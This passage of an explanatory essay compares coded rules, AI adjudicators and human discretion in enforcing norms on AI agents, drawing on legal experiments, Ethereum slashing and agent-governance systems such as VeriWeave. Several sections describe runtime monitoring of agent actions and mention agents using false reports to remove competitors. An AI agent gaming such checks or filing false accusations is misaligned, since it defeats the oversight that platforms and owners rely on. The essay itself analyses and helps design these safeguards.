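The marketplace's limit of 100 requests an hour leaves similar gaps. If an agent sends 90 requests in the ten minutes before eight o'clock and another 90 in the ten minutes after, it obeys a limit on each clock hour but breaks a limit on any 60-minute period. The coder must also decide whether the oxygen agent's 130 requests count as one violation or thirty. Under graduated sanctions, thirty violations could take it from good standing to suspension within seconds, before its owner could read the first warning.

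Coding the norm therefore moves some discretion from the moderator to the programmer, who uses it once, for everyone, before any case arises. Enforcement becomes deterministic, and the owner can inspect it if they can see the code or a specification that matches it. The sentence "no more than 100 requests an hour" is not enough, because different programs could implement it differently. Unlike a moderator, who knows that the job is to decide cases, a programmer may also not notice that they are making a legal choice.

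### When a machine catches everyone

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that inefficiency and indeterminacy have value in automated enforcement and that governments should preserve them. They write that people are slower than machines but better at ethical decisions that depend on context, and that human inefficiency also protects the public against perfect enforcement of the law.

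The arithmetic of deterrence supports part of this argument. If police catch one speeder in 50, a $100 fine has an expected cost of $2. A system that catches every speeder and keeps the same fine raises that cost to $100, even though nobody has voted for a harsher law. However, a legislature could correct for this by cutting the fine to $2 or writing a tolerance into the limit. Either would be fairer than relying on slow police work, which spares drivers by luck. The argument is stronger for facts that nobody thought to put into the code, such as a sick passenger, because a general cut in fines doesn't distinguish the driver carrying that passenger from other speeders.

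### Rules about sequences of actions

Some norms for AI agents are harder to code than a speed limit because no single action breaks them. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and later sends an email outside the organisation. It may have permission for both actions, but together they could leak the data. Ordinary access control can block either action altogether but usually doesn't check what the agent did before.

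Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each action against a policy, which they define as a deterministic function of the agent's identity, its steps so far, its proposed next step, and the state of the organisation. The function returns the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. A policy engine uses these probabilities to keep the expected number of violations across all the organisation's agents within a set bound.

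The function is deterministic, but someone must still decide what its output should be. Suppose it gives an email a 0.3 probability of leaking something. A platform that blocks anything above 0.2 would stop the email, and one with a cutoff of 0.4 would let it through. The agent's owner would need to know both the probability and the cutoff to predict the result, and would have trouble contesting the 0.3 without data on how often similar emails leaked something. Kaptein and colleagues list the calibration of these risks as an open problem. Their paper is conceptual and does not test how well such a policy would perform.

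### A war crimes appeal before GPT-4o

A platform can also leave its norm in ordinary language and have a language model apply it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case and compared it with human judges.

The materials came from an earlier experiment by Spamann and Kloehn (2016), *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, which gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a case adapted from a real one at an international tribunal. The briefs focused on one easily understandable point of law. The experiment varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent and whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically, though the defendant's character had no legal relevance. Each judge decided one of the four resulting versions of the case.

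The precedent had a strong effect on GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students in the same experiment had behaved similarly. By contrast, the defendant's character influenced the judges more than the precedent did. The law professors whom Spamann and Kloehn surveyed had expected the precedent to have the stronger effect. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o act more like the judges, with little success.

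The comparison rests on 31 human judges, about eight for each version of the case, so the size of the effects among them is uncertain. The precedent was also deliberately weak, so judges who gave it little weight may have been making a reasonable legal judgment instead of ignoring the law.

### A rule and a standard before the same judge

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), bears more directly on the choice between rules and standards. It repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a car accident case.

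Each judge sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming or South Dakota and had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The two people in the case lived in one of those two states and had their accident in the other. Wyoming uses a rule, *lex loci delicti*, that applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which courts usually take to be the shared home state on such facts. The choice could determine whether a cap on damages applied. The experiment also varied whether the facts made the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

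Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, unlike in the war crimes case. In a 2021 draft, they had claimed stronger evidence for a difference between rules and standards, and noted that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

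Judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the older rule about the place of the accident. Critics had predicted that open-ended standards would let judges decide in biased ways, as Spamann and Klerman explain in a summary of the work, but these judges did not use the standard's freedom that way. Some of the gap between a published norm and its enforcement may therefore come from habit.

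GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in every version of the case, under both the rule and the standard, and Posner and Saran report the same for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The human judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a lecture described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said the judges' decisions were inconsistent and occasionally contained factual or legal errors.

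The form of the norm made no difference for these two models, but this result may not extend to new standards. American courts have applied the standard in this experiment to many accidents, and their decisions give it much of the definiteness of a rule, as with Korobkin's habitable flat. A new marketplace that bans "inconsiderate use" has no such decisions for the model to learn from. If the result did hold in general, an agent's owner could predict an AI adjudicator's decision under a standard as easily as under a rule, and rules would lose one of their main advantages.

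The models might also have learned about the experiments themselves. The results of both human studies were public before OpenAI released GPT-5, and Klerman and Spamann's draft was also available before the release of GPT-4o. A new case with the same structure would better test whether the models can work out the answer.

### Consistency or rigidity?

Posner and Saran call a decision an error if it departs from the law. They acknowledge that this may be unfair to the judges, because a standard gives judges discretion and some apparent errors may be legitimate uses of it. The same doubt applies to *Judge AI*, where GPT-4o followed the law more closely than the judges did. The students did too, and in his lecture Posner asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

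Ignoring sympathy is clearly right in some cases. If two agents flood the marketplace with identical requests and only one sends a charming apology, both should get the same penalty. A moderator who gives the apologetic agent a lighter penalty is letting an irrelevant difference affect the outcome, and an adjudicator that behaves like GPT-4o would be fairer.

The oxygen agent is a harder case, because an adjudicator that follows the limit to the letter will suspend it. A human judge may think the limit was meant to prevent congestion, not to punish a search for medical equipment at a quiet hour. On that view, applying the text strictly is unjust, even if the adjudicator does so consistently. The reply is that an owner who relied on the text, and left a useful search unfinished at 100 requests, has a fair complaint if others can break the limit for reasons the marketplace never announced.

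Neither experiment shows how a model would handle the oxygen case. Both varied sympathies that were designed to be legally irrelevant, so a model could score well by ignoring them. A better test would add a fact that the norm's drafter did not foresee but would have wanted to count. Until someone runs that test, a platform that relies on a language model would be wise to write its grounds for leniency into the norm. If a published list of factors includes medical emergencies, even a very literal adjudicator has to consider them.

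Posner pointed out that language models produce plausible legal arguments, but that these may not be what led to their decisions. An owner who studies the stated reasons for one suspension could therefore draw the wrong lesson about how to avoid the next.

### The same question, asked again

The perfect record in *Silicon Formalism* was achieved on a problem with a conventional answer. Models disagree much more when the answer depends on a contested view of what law is for.

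*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (2026) asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity comes along and damages would fully compensate the other party. In the baseline condition, on economically identical facts, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Gemini Pro was less consistent, recommending it 71.3% of the time.

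The choice of model can therefore be another hidden form of discretion. Suppose a marketplace asks its adjudicator whether an agent acted reasonably when it cancelled an order to take a better one and paid full compensation. If the models' judgments on breach carry over to such cases, switching from Claude to GPT-5 could reverse nearly every decision, even though the published norm stayed the same. Owners could anticipate this only if the marketplace named the model and announced any replacement in advance.

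In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi put five legal questions to a model, reworded each 2,000 times, and found that the answers changed with the phrasing. Choi also compared three newer models with human respondents. The models' answers differed from the average human answer by 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points.

Individual people are also far from the average. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) calculates from Choi's data that a typical respondent misses it by 21 to 23 points. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 19.7, and Claude Opus 4.1 did about as well, at 22.9. Changes in presentation also affect people. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which the order of the evidence, and requests for an interim opinion, affected how even judges assessed criminal cases.

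When different moderators decide cases, their errors partly cancel out across many cases. If a platform replaces them with one model, the errors may all go the same way, and an agent whose logs contain a phrase that triggers the error could lose every time.

### Consistent, correct and unbiased

A verdict is repeatable if the adjudicator reaches it again when given the same case, but a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. For example, the program that issues 600 tickets for two stretches of speeding gives the same result on every run.

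An adjudicator with a good overall record can still be biased. It might decide 95% of cases correctly but make all its mistakes against agents whose logs are in Portuguese. Conversely, an adjudicator that tossed a fair coin for each case would favour nobody, but its verdicts would be neither repeatable nor reliably correct.

Studies can blur these properties when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average sentence from a group of judges as its benchmark, while acknowledging that the correct sentence is unknown. Every model tested deviated less from that average than the judges did. The study suggests on this basis that, with proper prompting, language models can give more accurate sentences than human judges.

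That inference holds only if the judges' average is close to the right answer. Suppose three moderators would fine an agent 100, 200 and 300, and a model would fine it 220. The model is 20 away from the moderators' average of 200, while the moderators are on average about 67 away from it. But if all three overestimate the harm and the right fine is 100, the model is off by 120 and the most lenient moderator is exactly right. A model that has learned from human decisions could reproduce a bias that the moderators share, and it would then be scored as accurate on this benchmark.

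### Seven findings of violation in ten

Suppose the marketplace replaces its limit with a written standard, "do not burden other users unreasonably", and has a language model apply it. The owner of the oxygen agent gets permission to test the model and submits the same log ten times. The model finds a violation seven times.

The natural estimate is that a single hearing would go against the agent with a probability of 0.7, but with only ten trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. If a suspension costs 220 and the search is worth 100, the expected sanction could be anywhere from 88 to 196, so the owner still can't be sure whether the search is worth the risk. More trials would narrow the estimate, but the outcome of one hearing would be uncertain even if the probability were known to be exactly 0.7. At that probability, two agents with identical logs would receive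 different verdicts 42% of the time.

The marketplace could run the model several times on each case and take the majority verdict. If the runs are independent and the true probability is 0.7, the results are as follows.

| Runs per case | Chance of finding a violation | Chance that two identical logs get different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 42% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% |
| 11 | 92% | 14% |
| 21 | 97% | 5% |

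Voting makes the outcome more predictable by magnifying the model's existing tendency. If the emergency means that the correct verdict is "no violation", a single run is right 30% of the time, and a vote of eleven runs only 8% of the time. Voting improves accuracy only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong. If the model is evenly split, adding votes does not make the outcome more predictable. All the votes also come from the same model reading the same prompt, so voting does not remove a shared misunderstanding or bias, though a panel of different adjudicators might.

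A language model usually chooses its words partly by chance, and a random seed determines the sequence of random numbers behind those choices. Holding the seed, the model and the rest of the software constant should make the adjudicator deterministic, so an auditor can replay its decisions.

However, about seven seeds in ten would produce a verdict against the oxygen agent, and the marketplace's choice of seed doesn't depend on what the agent did. An operator could also try several seeds and keep one that gives the verdict it wants. Even a fixed seed guarantees the same result only for an exact copy of the case, and real cases rarely have identical input. A different timestamp or account name can change the words the model generates, so two agents that behaved identically might still receive different verdicts.

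Predictability would improve more if owners could submit a plan and get a binding answer before they act. The oxygen agent's owner would then know whether 130 requests were acceptable that evening, however the model reached its answer. The marketplace would have to limit resubmissions, because an owner who could keep rewording a bad plan would soon get it approved. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts would be 83%.

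A majority vote also discards useful information, because disagreement between runs shows that a case is close. Posner prefers that a person decide close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." The marketplace could run the model ten times, accept its verdict only if at least nine runs agree, and send every other case to a moderator. This would send the oxygen agent's case to a moderator about 85% of the time.

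## Software that imposes penalties automatically, and its human exceptions

Sending close cases to a moderator works only if one is available and has the power to intervene. Ethereum, a public ledger that thousands of computers maintain together, imposes some penalties without such a moderator. Since December 2020, its software has destroyed part of the deposit of any operator it detects breaking certain rules, a penalty called slashing. The operators are people and companies, so their record is better evidence of how automatic penalties work in practice than of how AI agents would respond to them.

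### Offences that software can prove

A validator is a program that checks new blocks of transactions and votes on which ones belong in the ledger. To run one, an operator deposits at least 32 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. The validator signs every message with its own secret key. It votes regularly, and the protocol occasionally picks it at random to propose a block. It earns ether for both.

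Ethereum's documentation, *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, separates poor performance from dishonesty. A validator that misses a required vote usually loses about as much as the vote would have earned. Slashing is for three offences:

- proposing two different blocks for the same slot, which is a single turn at adding a block
- casting two conflicting votes for the same target
- casting a vote that "surrounds" another of its own votes

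Each vote links an earlier checkpoint in the ledger to a later one. For example, if a validator links checkpoint 11 to 14 and also links 10 to 15, the second vote surrounds the first, which could help to rewrite the ledger's history.

In all three offences, the validator signs two conflicting messages with the same key, and the signed messages are the proof. Whoever proposes the next block can include them and collect a small reward, and every other computer on the network can check the signatures. An accuser cannot forge the second signature, so a false report has no effect, unlike in Ye and Steinhardt's experiment, where agents could use false reports to remove competitors.

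The same requirement means the rule misses some misconduct. A validator that keeps a rival's transactions out of its blocks keeps its deposit, because it has not contradicted itself. The protocol does penalise absence in some cases. If so many validators are absent that the rest cannot reach the two-thirds majority needed to finalise blocks, it gradually drains the absent validators' deposits until the rest can reach that majority. The rate is the same for a boycott as for a power cut, because the software cannot detect why a validator is absent.

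### What a slashing costs

A slashed validator first loses 1/4,096 of its balance, a fraction set in Ethereum's protocol specification, *beacon chain*. For a 32 ETH validator, this is 0.0078125 ETH. The protocol then keeps the rest of the deposit locked for about 36 days and charges the validator as if it were missing every vote. *Beyond the Basics*, a guide by Figment, a company that runs validators, puts this charge at about 0.05 ETH.

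Halfway through, on day 18, comes the correlation penalty, which depends on how many others the protocol has slashed. eth2book.info's *Part 2*, from Benjamin Edgington's guide to the protocol, gives the formula as

min(B, 3SB/T),

where B is the validator's balance, S is the total balance of all validators slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T is the total balance of all active validators. Suppose T is 40 million ETH.

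| Share of all deposits slashed in the window | Initial penalty | Correlation penalty | Missed votes | Total loss for a 32 ETH validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One validator only | 0.008 | under 0.0001 | 0.05 | about 0.06 ETH |
| 1% | 0.008 | 0.96 | 0.05 | about 1.02 ETH |
| 5% | 0.008 | 4.80 | 0.05 | about 4.86 ETH |
| One third or more | 0.008 | everything left | – | 32 ETH |

In the isolated case, most of the loss comes from the missed votes and about an eighth from the initial penalty. In the mass case, nearly all of the loss comes from the correlation penalty.

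The multiplier is 3 so that offenders lose their entire deposits once those who voted for two conflicting versions of the ledger hold one-third of all deposits. An attacker needs at least that share to finalise both versions, because each needs the backing of two-thirds of deposits, and two majorities of that size must overlap by at least one-third.

Software cannot determine why operators signed two messages, so the formula uses the number who did so at about the same time as a substitute for judging intent. This works badly when many honest operators share a fault. If a bug in a popular validator program caused the holders of 5% of deposits to sign conflicting votes, they would lose 15% of their deposits, just as conspirators would. The documentation presents this as an incentive to spread validators across different programs.

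It also means that an operator can know the rule and still not know the penalty. The formula is deterministic and public, but the amount can be anything from 0.06 to 32 ETH, depending on what other operators do over the next 18 days. A moderator who could choose any penalty up to a published cap of 1 ETH would give operators a narrower range to plan for.

### The operators it caught

As far as Edgington could determine, every slashing but one happened because an operator had run the same validator key on two machines at once, perhaps in a misguided attempt to avoid downtime. These cases suggest mistakes rather than malice, although the documentation describes slashable acts as "very difficult to do accidentally" and as signs of malicious intent.

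An operator can easily make this mistake with a backup machine that holds a copy of the key. When the main machine loses its connection, the backup takes over. If the main machine then returns and neither machine detects the other, both vote, and eventually they vote differently. Both signatures are genuine, so the proof is conclusive, even though nobody has attacked anything.

Edgington thought the initial penalty "unduly harsh" to such operators and argued for abolishing it. He also reports that Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, said one reason for slashing validators that propose two blocks was to discourage operators from running a primary and a backup machine at the same time. To that extent the rule punished what its designer wanted to punish, so calling these cases errors of the rule goes too far. The penalty was harsh because it made no allowance for an operator who had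 misunderstood.

The exception in Edgington's record was a proposer that attacked a relay, a go-between that passes ready-made blocks to validators. US prosecutors later alleged that two brothers took about $25 million in cryptocurrency through an attack of this kind in April 2023. The initial penalty for a slashing was then at most 1 ETH, or roughly $2,000. Detection was close to certain, but the penalty was still thousands of times too small to meet the deterrence condition. Its designers had set it to protect the ledger from being rewritten, and the gain from this attack did not come from rewriting the ledger.

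There may have been so few deliberate offences because slashing deters attackers very well. It is also possible that hardly anybody wanted to attack, or that a successful attack would have needed more ether than anyone could assemble. The record doesn't show how much each explanation matters, because Ethereum has never run this system without slashing.

### People still set the penalty

Ethereum's software imposes each slashing without an official's decision, but developers have repeatedly changed the size of the penalty, and operators put each change into effect by installing an upgrade. Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* lists the approximate loss from a slashing in each period.

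| Version of the protocol | Approximate initial loss for a 32 ETH validator |
|---|---|
| Phase 0 (from launch) | 0.25 ETH |
| Altair | 0.5 ETH |
| Bellatrix | 1 ETH |
| Electra | 0.0078 ETH |

The first two increases were planned. According to eth2book.info, the developers wanted lighter penalties while everyone got used to the system, and they raised the multiplier in the correlation formula from one to three over the same period.

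The last change cut the initial penalty by a factor of 128. Electra also raised the maximum balance that counts in a single validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH, so that big operators could merge many small validators into one. Under the old fraction of 1/32, a validator with 2,048 ETH would have immediately lost 64 ETH for a single mistake. It now loses 0.5 ETH. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, written while the change was under discussion, considered penalties that would grow more slowly than a validator's balance. The adopted rule keeps the penalty proportional to the balance but lowers the fraction to 1/4,096.

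This kind of flexibility is slow. An operator slashed under Bellatrix for a faulty backup lost about 1 ETH, and the later reform did not help that operator. Changes to the rule are also easy to miss, and publishing a rule makes it inspectable only if the plain-language description is updated when the code changes. In July 2026, the introduction to Ethereum's own documentation still gave the possible loss as up to 1 ETH, while a later paragraph on the same page gave the new figure.

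### When a community overrode its code

Ethereum's users made a far more dramatic exception four years before slashing began. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. In the spring of 2016, people sent it about 12 million ether, worth some $150 million, in return for votes on how to invest the money. Under the fund's published terms, its code took priority over any description of the code in words.

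When a member withdrew money, a flaw in the code caused the program to send the ether before reducing the member's balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this with a program that started another withdrawal each time it received a payment, before the balance had changed. The code allowed every step, and the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million.

The code also held the ether in a separate account for several weeks before the attacker could spend it, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do. Developers dropped a plan to freeze the account after researchers found that it would leave the network open to attack. The remaining proposal was a "hard fork", a new version of Ethereum's software that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it.

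Supporters of returning the ether argued that taking it was plainly theft, that nobody had meant to permit it, and that the attacker had not yet passed it on, so returning it would not affect anyone else's payments. They also worried about leaving so much ether with an attacker, since Ethereum was already planning to give voting power to people who deposited it.

Opponents replied that the investors had agreed to be bound by the code. They argued that if influential people could undo one result they disliked, nobody could rely on the next, and governments or companies would soon ask for exceptions. Some supporters of the fork had money in The DAO. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, a large majority supported the fork, but the voters held only a small fraction of all ether.

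The fork took effect on 20 July 2016, and most of the network adopted it. A minority kept running the old software, and their ledger, on which the attacker still had the ether, survives as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who held ether before the split then had coins on both ledgers.

In this case people used discretion to deal with a flaw that nobody had foreseen when writing the code, which is what its defenders say it is for. But discretion led to different outcomes in similar cases. In November 2017, a user disabled a piece of shared code and permanently froze more than 500,000 ether in other people's digital wallets. A proposal to restore the ether failed to win enough support, even though restoring it would have taken nothing from anyone and the owners were no more to blame than The DAO's investors. A person who lost money to faulty code could not have predicted the second decision from the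 first.

The fork was also very hard to arrange. Thousands of operators had to choose which software to run, and some members left the community for good. That difficulty and loss help make other promises in Ethereum's code believable. If a marketplace's staff can lift a suspension with one click, they have no similar deterrent when they are tempted to forgive.

### Faults that people must judge

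EigenLayer, which launched on Ethereum in 2023, lets validators also pledge their deposits to other services, such as market price feeds. Those services need their own penalty rules, and many of their worst failures don't produce contradictory signatures.

Its designers therefore distinguish between objective and intersubjective faults. Software can establish an objective fault from signed messages and mathematics alone. Any reasonable observer would recognise an intersubjective fault, but no program can prove it. For example, if a price feed reports that a bitcoin costs one dollar, everyone can see that the price is wrong, but the ledger contains no true price to compare it with.

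EigenLayer's 2024 paper on its EIGEN token proposes handling faults of the second kind with a planned version of the Ethereum split. A challenger creates a new copy of the token in which the accused operators have lost their deposits. Users and exchanges then decide which copy to regard as the real one. This is still a collective judgment, though no committee issues it, and it works only if people are paying attention.

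EigenLayer's earlier white paper gave a committee a narrower job, with the power to cancel penalties but not impose them. A bug in a service's slashing code might destroy honest operators' deposits, so well-known community members would be able to veto a slashing before it took effect. When slashing went live in April 2025, EigenLayer let each service choose its own procedure. Its published code includes one version that slashes immediately and another that gives a committee a fixed period to object.

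A veto of this kind can protect honest operators without weakening deterrence much, if the committee is reasonably good. Suppose a service's code slashes 90% of operators who break a rule and, because of a bug, 10% of those who do not. Deterrence depends on the difference between these rates, p − q, which is 0.80. A committee that cancels eight in ten wrongful slashings and, by mistake, one in ten rightful ones lowers the rates to 81% and 2%. The difference is then 0.79, but the service slashes only a fifth as many honest operators. The result would be much worse if the committee cancelled rightful slashings to protect its friends.

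Deposits for AI agents exist in a limited form. Olas, a registry of agent services on Ethereum and other ledgers, requires operators to post a bond for each agent. Its contract lets the agents in a service slash the bond of any one of them through an account they jointly control. The contract requires no proof of fault, so the punishment rests on the agents' collective decision. ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard for agent registries proposed in 2025, provides a place to record checks of an agent's work and leaves deposits and slashing to whoever carries out the checks. There appears to be no reliable public count of agents that have lost a bond under either arrangement, so these examples show that slashable deposits are feasible but offer little evidence about whether they change behaviour.

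### A ladder that nobody climbed

Other designs penalize AI agents by restricting their access instead of taking money. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes rules for a shared knowledge base in which agents submit, review and dispute entries. Penalties for violations escalate from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and eventually a ban. Because many agents keep no memory between runs, an agent or its operator can check the rules and the agent's current standing before it acts. The system enforces the restrictions whether or not the agent has checked.

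The ladder of sanctions makes an exception for agents that are faulty rather than manipulative. Formatting errors, duplicate submissions and random votes suggest a software fault, while errors that consistently favour bad entries suggest manipulation. The system quarantines a faulty agent, giving its votes less weight and putting its submissions in a slow queue, but does not move it up the ladder. If the operator fails to repair it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply. Ethereum makes no such exception for an operator with a faulty backup. The distinction requires someone to judge whether errors are random or biased, and an attacker has a reason to make biased errors look random.

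Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents that followed simple scripts, such as honest, lazy or malicious behaviour, and did not use language models. He ran each of two scenarios 30 times, for 500 rounds per run. The sanctions were never triggered, so switching them off left every reported result unchanged, with 82.6% of accepted entries meeting the quality threshold in the milder scenario and 80.7% in the harsher one. Agents that voted against the eventual outcome lost reputation and therefore voting weight, which may have limited the damage before any of them accumulated enough violations for a warning. The thresholds for sanctions may also have been too lenient.

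The paper reports that 3.3% of honest and broken agents in the milder scenario wrongly received sanctions of the second level or higher. This is hard to reconcile with the account above, in which no agent in that scenario reached even the first level. The figure is the same with sanctions switched off, so it cannot measure penalties that the software imposed. The paper's argument that the ladder will rarely punish the innocent therefore remains untested.

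### Sending unknown cases to a person

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a program of the same name that checks each action an organisation's AI agents try to take with their tools before it happens. The program blocks the action if any matching rule denies it, regardless of the other rules. Otherwise, it refers the action to a person if a rule requires review, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches. It allows all other actions.

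Each type of evidence counts separately, so ten weak documents cannot replace one approved change record. Some actions go to a person even when the paperwork is complete. For example, an agent trying to install new software on a live system may have an approved ticket, test results and a plan for undoing the change, but a human must still accept responsibility for the installation.

This design is closer to regimentation than to sanctions, because it stops actions rather than punishing them. It still bears on the choice between rules and judgment, and it is among the few such designs with substantial tests. On 60,000 artificial cases, the program gave the intended answer 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped. The team generated those answers from a policy with the same structure as the program, so the score mostly confirms that the software does what its designers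 meant. Tests that removed one part at a time were more informative. Without the fallback that sends unknown actions to review, the program wrongly allowed an action in 12.8% of cases.

A second test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people with relevant experience labelled them independently and agreed on all 150. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues compared these labels with the answers from VeriWeave, two established rule engines (OPA and Cedar) and a language model, Google's Gemma 4 31B.

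| Out of 150 cases | Each of the three rule engines | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the human reviewers | 120 | 146 |
| Permissible action sent to review | 30 | 1 |
| Prohibited action sent to review | 0 | 3 |
| Action wrongly allowed | 0 | 0 |

The model's judgment matched the reviewers far better than the rules did. But the engines' mistakes came from the team's written policy, which was more cautious than the two reviewers in 30 cases. A better policy might have closed the gap, and the paper warns against reading the result as a limit of rule engines in general. The model ran only once, on tidy summaries of the facts, and nobody tried to deceive it. The two reviewers also agreed on every case, which suggests that few of the cases were hard, and discretion ought to matter most in hard cases.

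The rule engines sent 50 cases to a person, 30 of them needlessly, whereas the model sent 24. In a marketplace with 1,000 cases a day in the same proportions, and five minutes per review, the rule engines would create about 28 hours of review work a day and the model about 13. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues caution that overloaded reviewers may approve cases mechanically or find ways around the system. A slow review can also be as bad for the user as a refusal, for example if the oxygen agent's 101st request waits in a queue until morning.

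### Decisions that an auditor can repeat

The main reason to make these designs deterministic is to allow audits. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a policy function must be deterministic, because otherwise the same conduct could lead to different decisions and nobody could verify the log. An auditor can rerun a deterministic function on the logged inputs and should get the same score.

In the oxygen case, suppose the log records 130 requests, a limit of 100 and a suspension. An auditor who reruns the rule and gets "no violation" has found a fault or a forgery. If the decision instead came from the AI adjudicator that finds a violation in seven of ten runs, a rerun will often differ from the log even when everyone behaved properly, so a mismatch wouldn't prove a fault or forgery in that case. The auditor could compare thousands of cases with their reruns and notice verdicts drifting against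 one group of owners, but couldn't tell whether any single decision was sound.

Kaptein and colleagues allow for AI judges in a footnote. The system can log the judge's answer as another step and then apply a deterministic rule to it. An auditor could confirm that a finding of "unreasonable use" led to the published penalty, but not that the finding was sound. This would be a form of structured discretion, which the paper does not test.

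Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, extend the idea with signed receipts. Each receipt ties an action to the exact versions of the permissions, the owner's rules and the website's rules that governed it. The agent signs first and the enforcement service signs over the agent's signature, so neither can later alter the record unnoticed. An outsider with the receipt, the public keys and the archived rules can repeat the decision without trusting the platform. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for this system but have not yet reported results.

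Rules change, so auditors need to know which version applied to each decision. An auditor who applied today's slashing fraction to a Bellatrix-era case would wrongly conclude that Ethereum had imposed a penalty 128 times too large. In VeriWeave's tests on artificial cases, removing the component that ties each decision to the policy in force at the time caused the system to wrongly allow actions in 6.7% of cases.

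All 30 of VeriWeave's needless reviews would still pass a replay audit, as would the slashing of every operator who only wanted a backup.

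## What the record of human enforcement shows

A replay audit can show that an enforcer followed its rule, but not whether an official's judgment would have worked better. Researchers have tried to compare the two in factory regulation, traffic enforcement and criminal courts. Several of their studies come closer to a direct comparison than any experiment with AI agents, because they estimate what happens when officials gain or lose discretion.

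### Choosing which factories to inspect

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with an environmental regulator in India that normally decided which industrial plants to inspect. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for one group of plants, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly better as a result.

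The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose, which suggested that poor targeting was to blame. But the experiment had changed both the number of inspections and the way of choosing them. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the regulator gets a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where it expects the largest reduction. Using the experiment to fit the model, they estimated that half the plants receive fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. They also estimated that inspections the regulator assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

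They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. The two findings are compatible. Suppose 10 plants in 100 are extreme polluters, and only visits to those plants achieve anything. Twenty random visits would reach two of them on average. A regulator that reached six would do three times as well, even though 14 of its 20 visits achieved nothing.

The study concerns which plants to inspect, not how to punish them. It also compares the regulator's judgment with a lottery, which is a weak form of rule. A published formula that sent inspectors to the plants with the worst past readings might match or beat the regulator's choices. But plants would then know which readings to keep low, so they could game the formula in a way they couldn't game a lottery.

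### Fitting the fine to the offender

Two other studies estimate the value of discretion over the penalty itself, and they reach opposite conclusions.

*Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (Kang and Silveira, 2021) examines how California punishes sewage treatment plants that break pollution limits. A serious violation carries a mandatory minimum penalty of $3,000. Beyond that, staff follow a published method that starts from the severity of the violation and the sensitivity of the water, then adjusts for factors such as intent, past violations and ability to pay. Regional boards can change the result, and did so in 24% of penalty actions between 2009 and 2015. This is a fairly loose form of structured discretion, since staff must decide how much each factor counts.

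A regulator with discretion can secure the same compliance with lower total fines, because compliance costs some plants more than others. Suppose careful operation would cut each of two plants from two violations a year to one, at a cost of $2,000 for the first plant and $8,000 for the second. A uniform fine has to be at least $8,000 per violation to make both plants careful. Each still has one violation a year, so together they pay $16,000 in fines. A regulator that knew each plant's costs could fine the first $2,000 per violation and the second $8,000. Both plants would be just as careful, but their fines would total $10,000.

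Kang and Silveira fitted a model of this kind to every violation recorded in California from 2000 to 2014. If regulators charged a fixed amount per violation, they would have to impose 10% more in penalties to get the same compliance. If every plant faced the same schedule of penalties, violations would fall by about 6% on average, but total penalties would rise, and the plants that posed the greatest threat to water quality would commit more violations.

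The discretion that improves deterrence also makes penalties less fair. In the example, the second plant pays four times as much as the first for an identical violation because compliance is harder for it. Kang and Silveira also found that regulators tended to treat violations in richer counties as more harmful and less costly to punish. Giving every plant a regulator with the same priorities, however, would reduce the variation in penalties by only 11%. The study could not observe what the public wanted, so it could not tell how far the regulators' priorities were right. If regulators had cared much more about pollution and thought punishment nearly costless, the model predicts half as many violations and 77% more in penalties.

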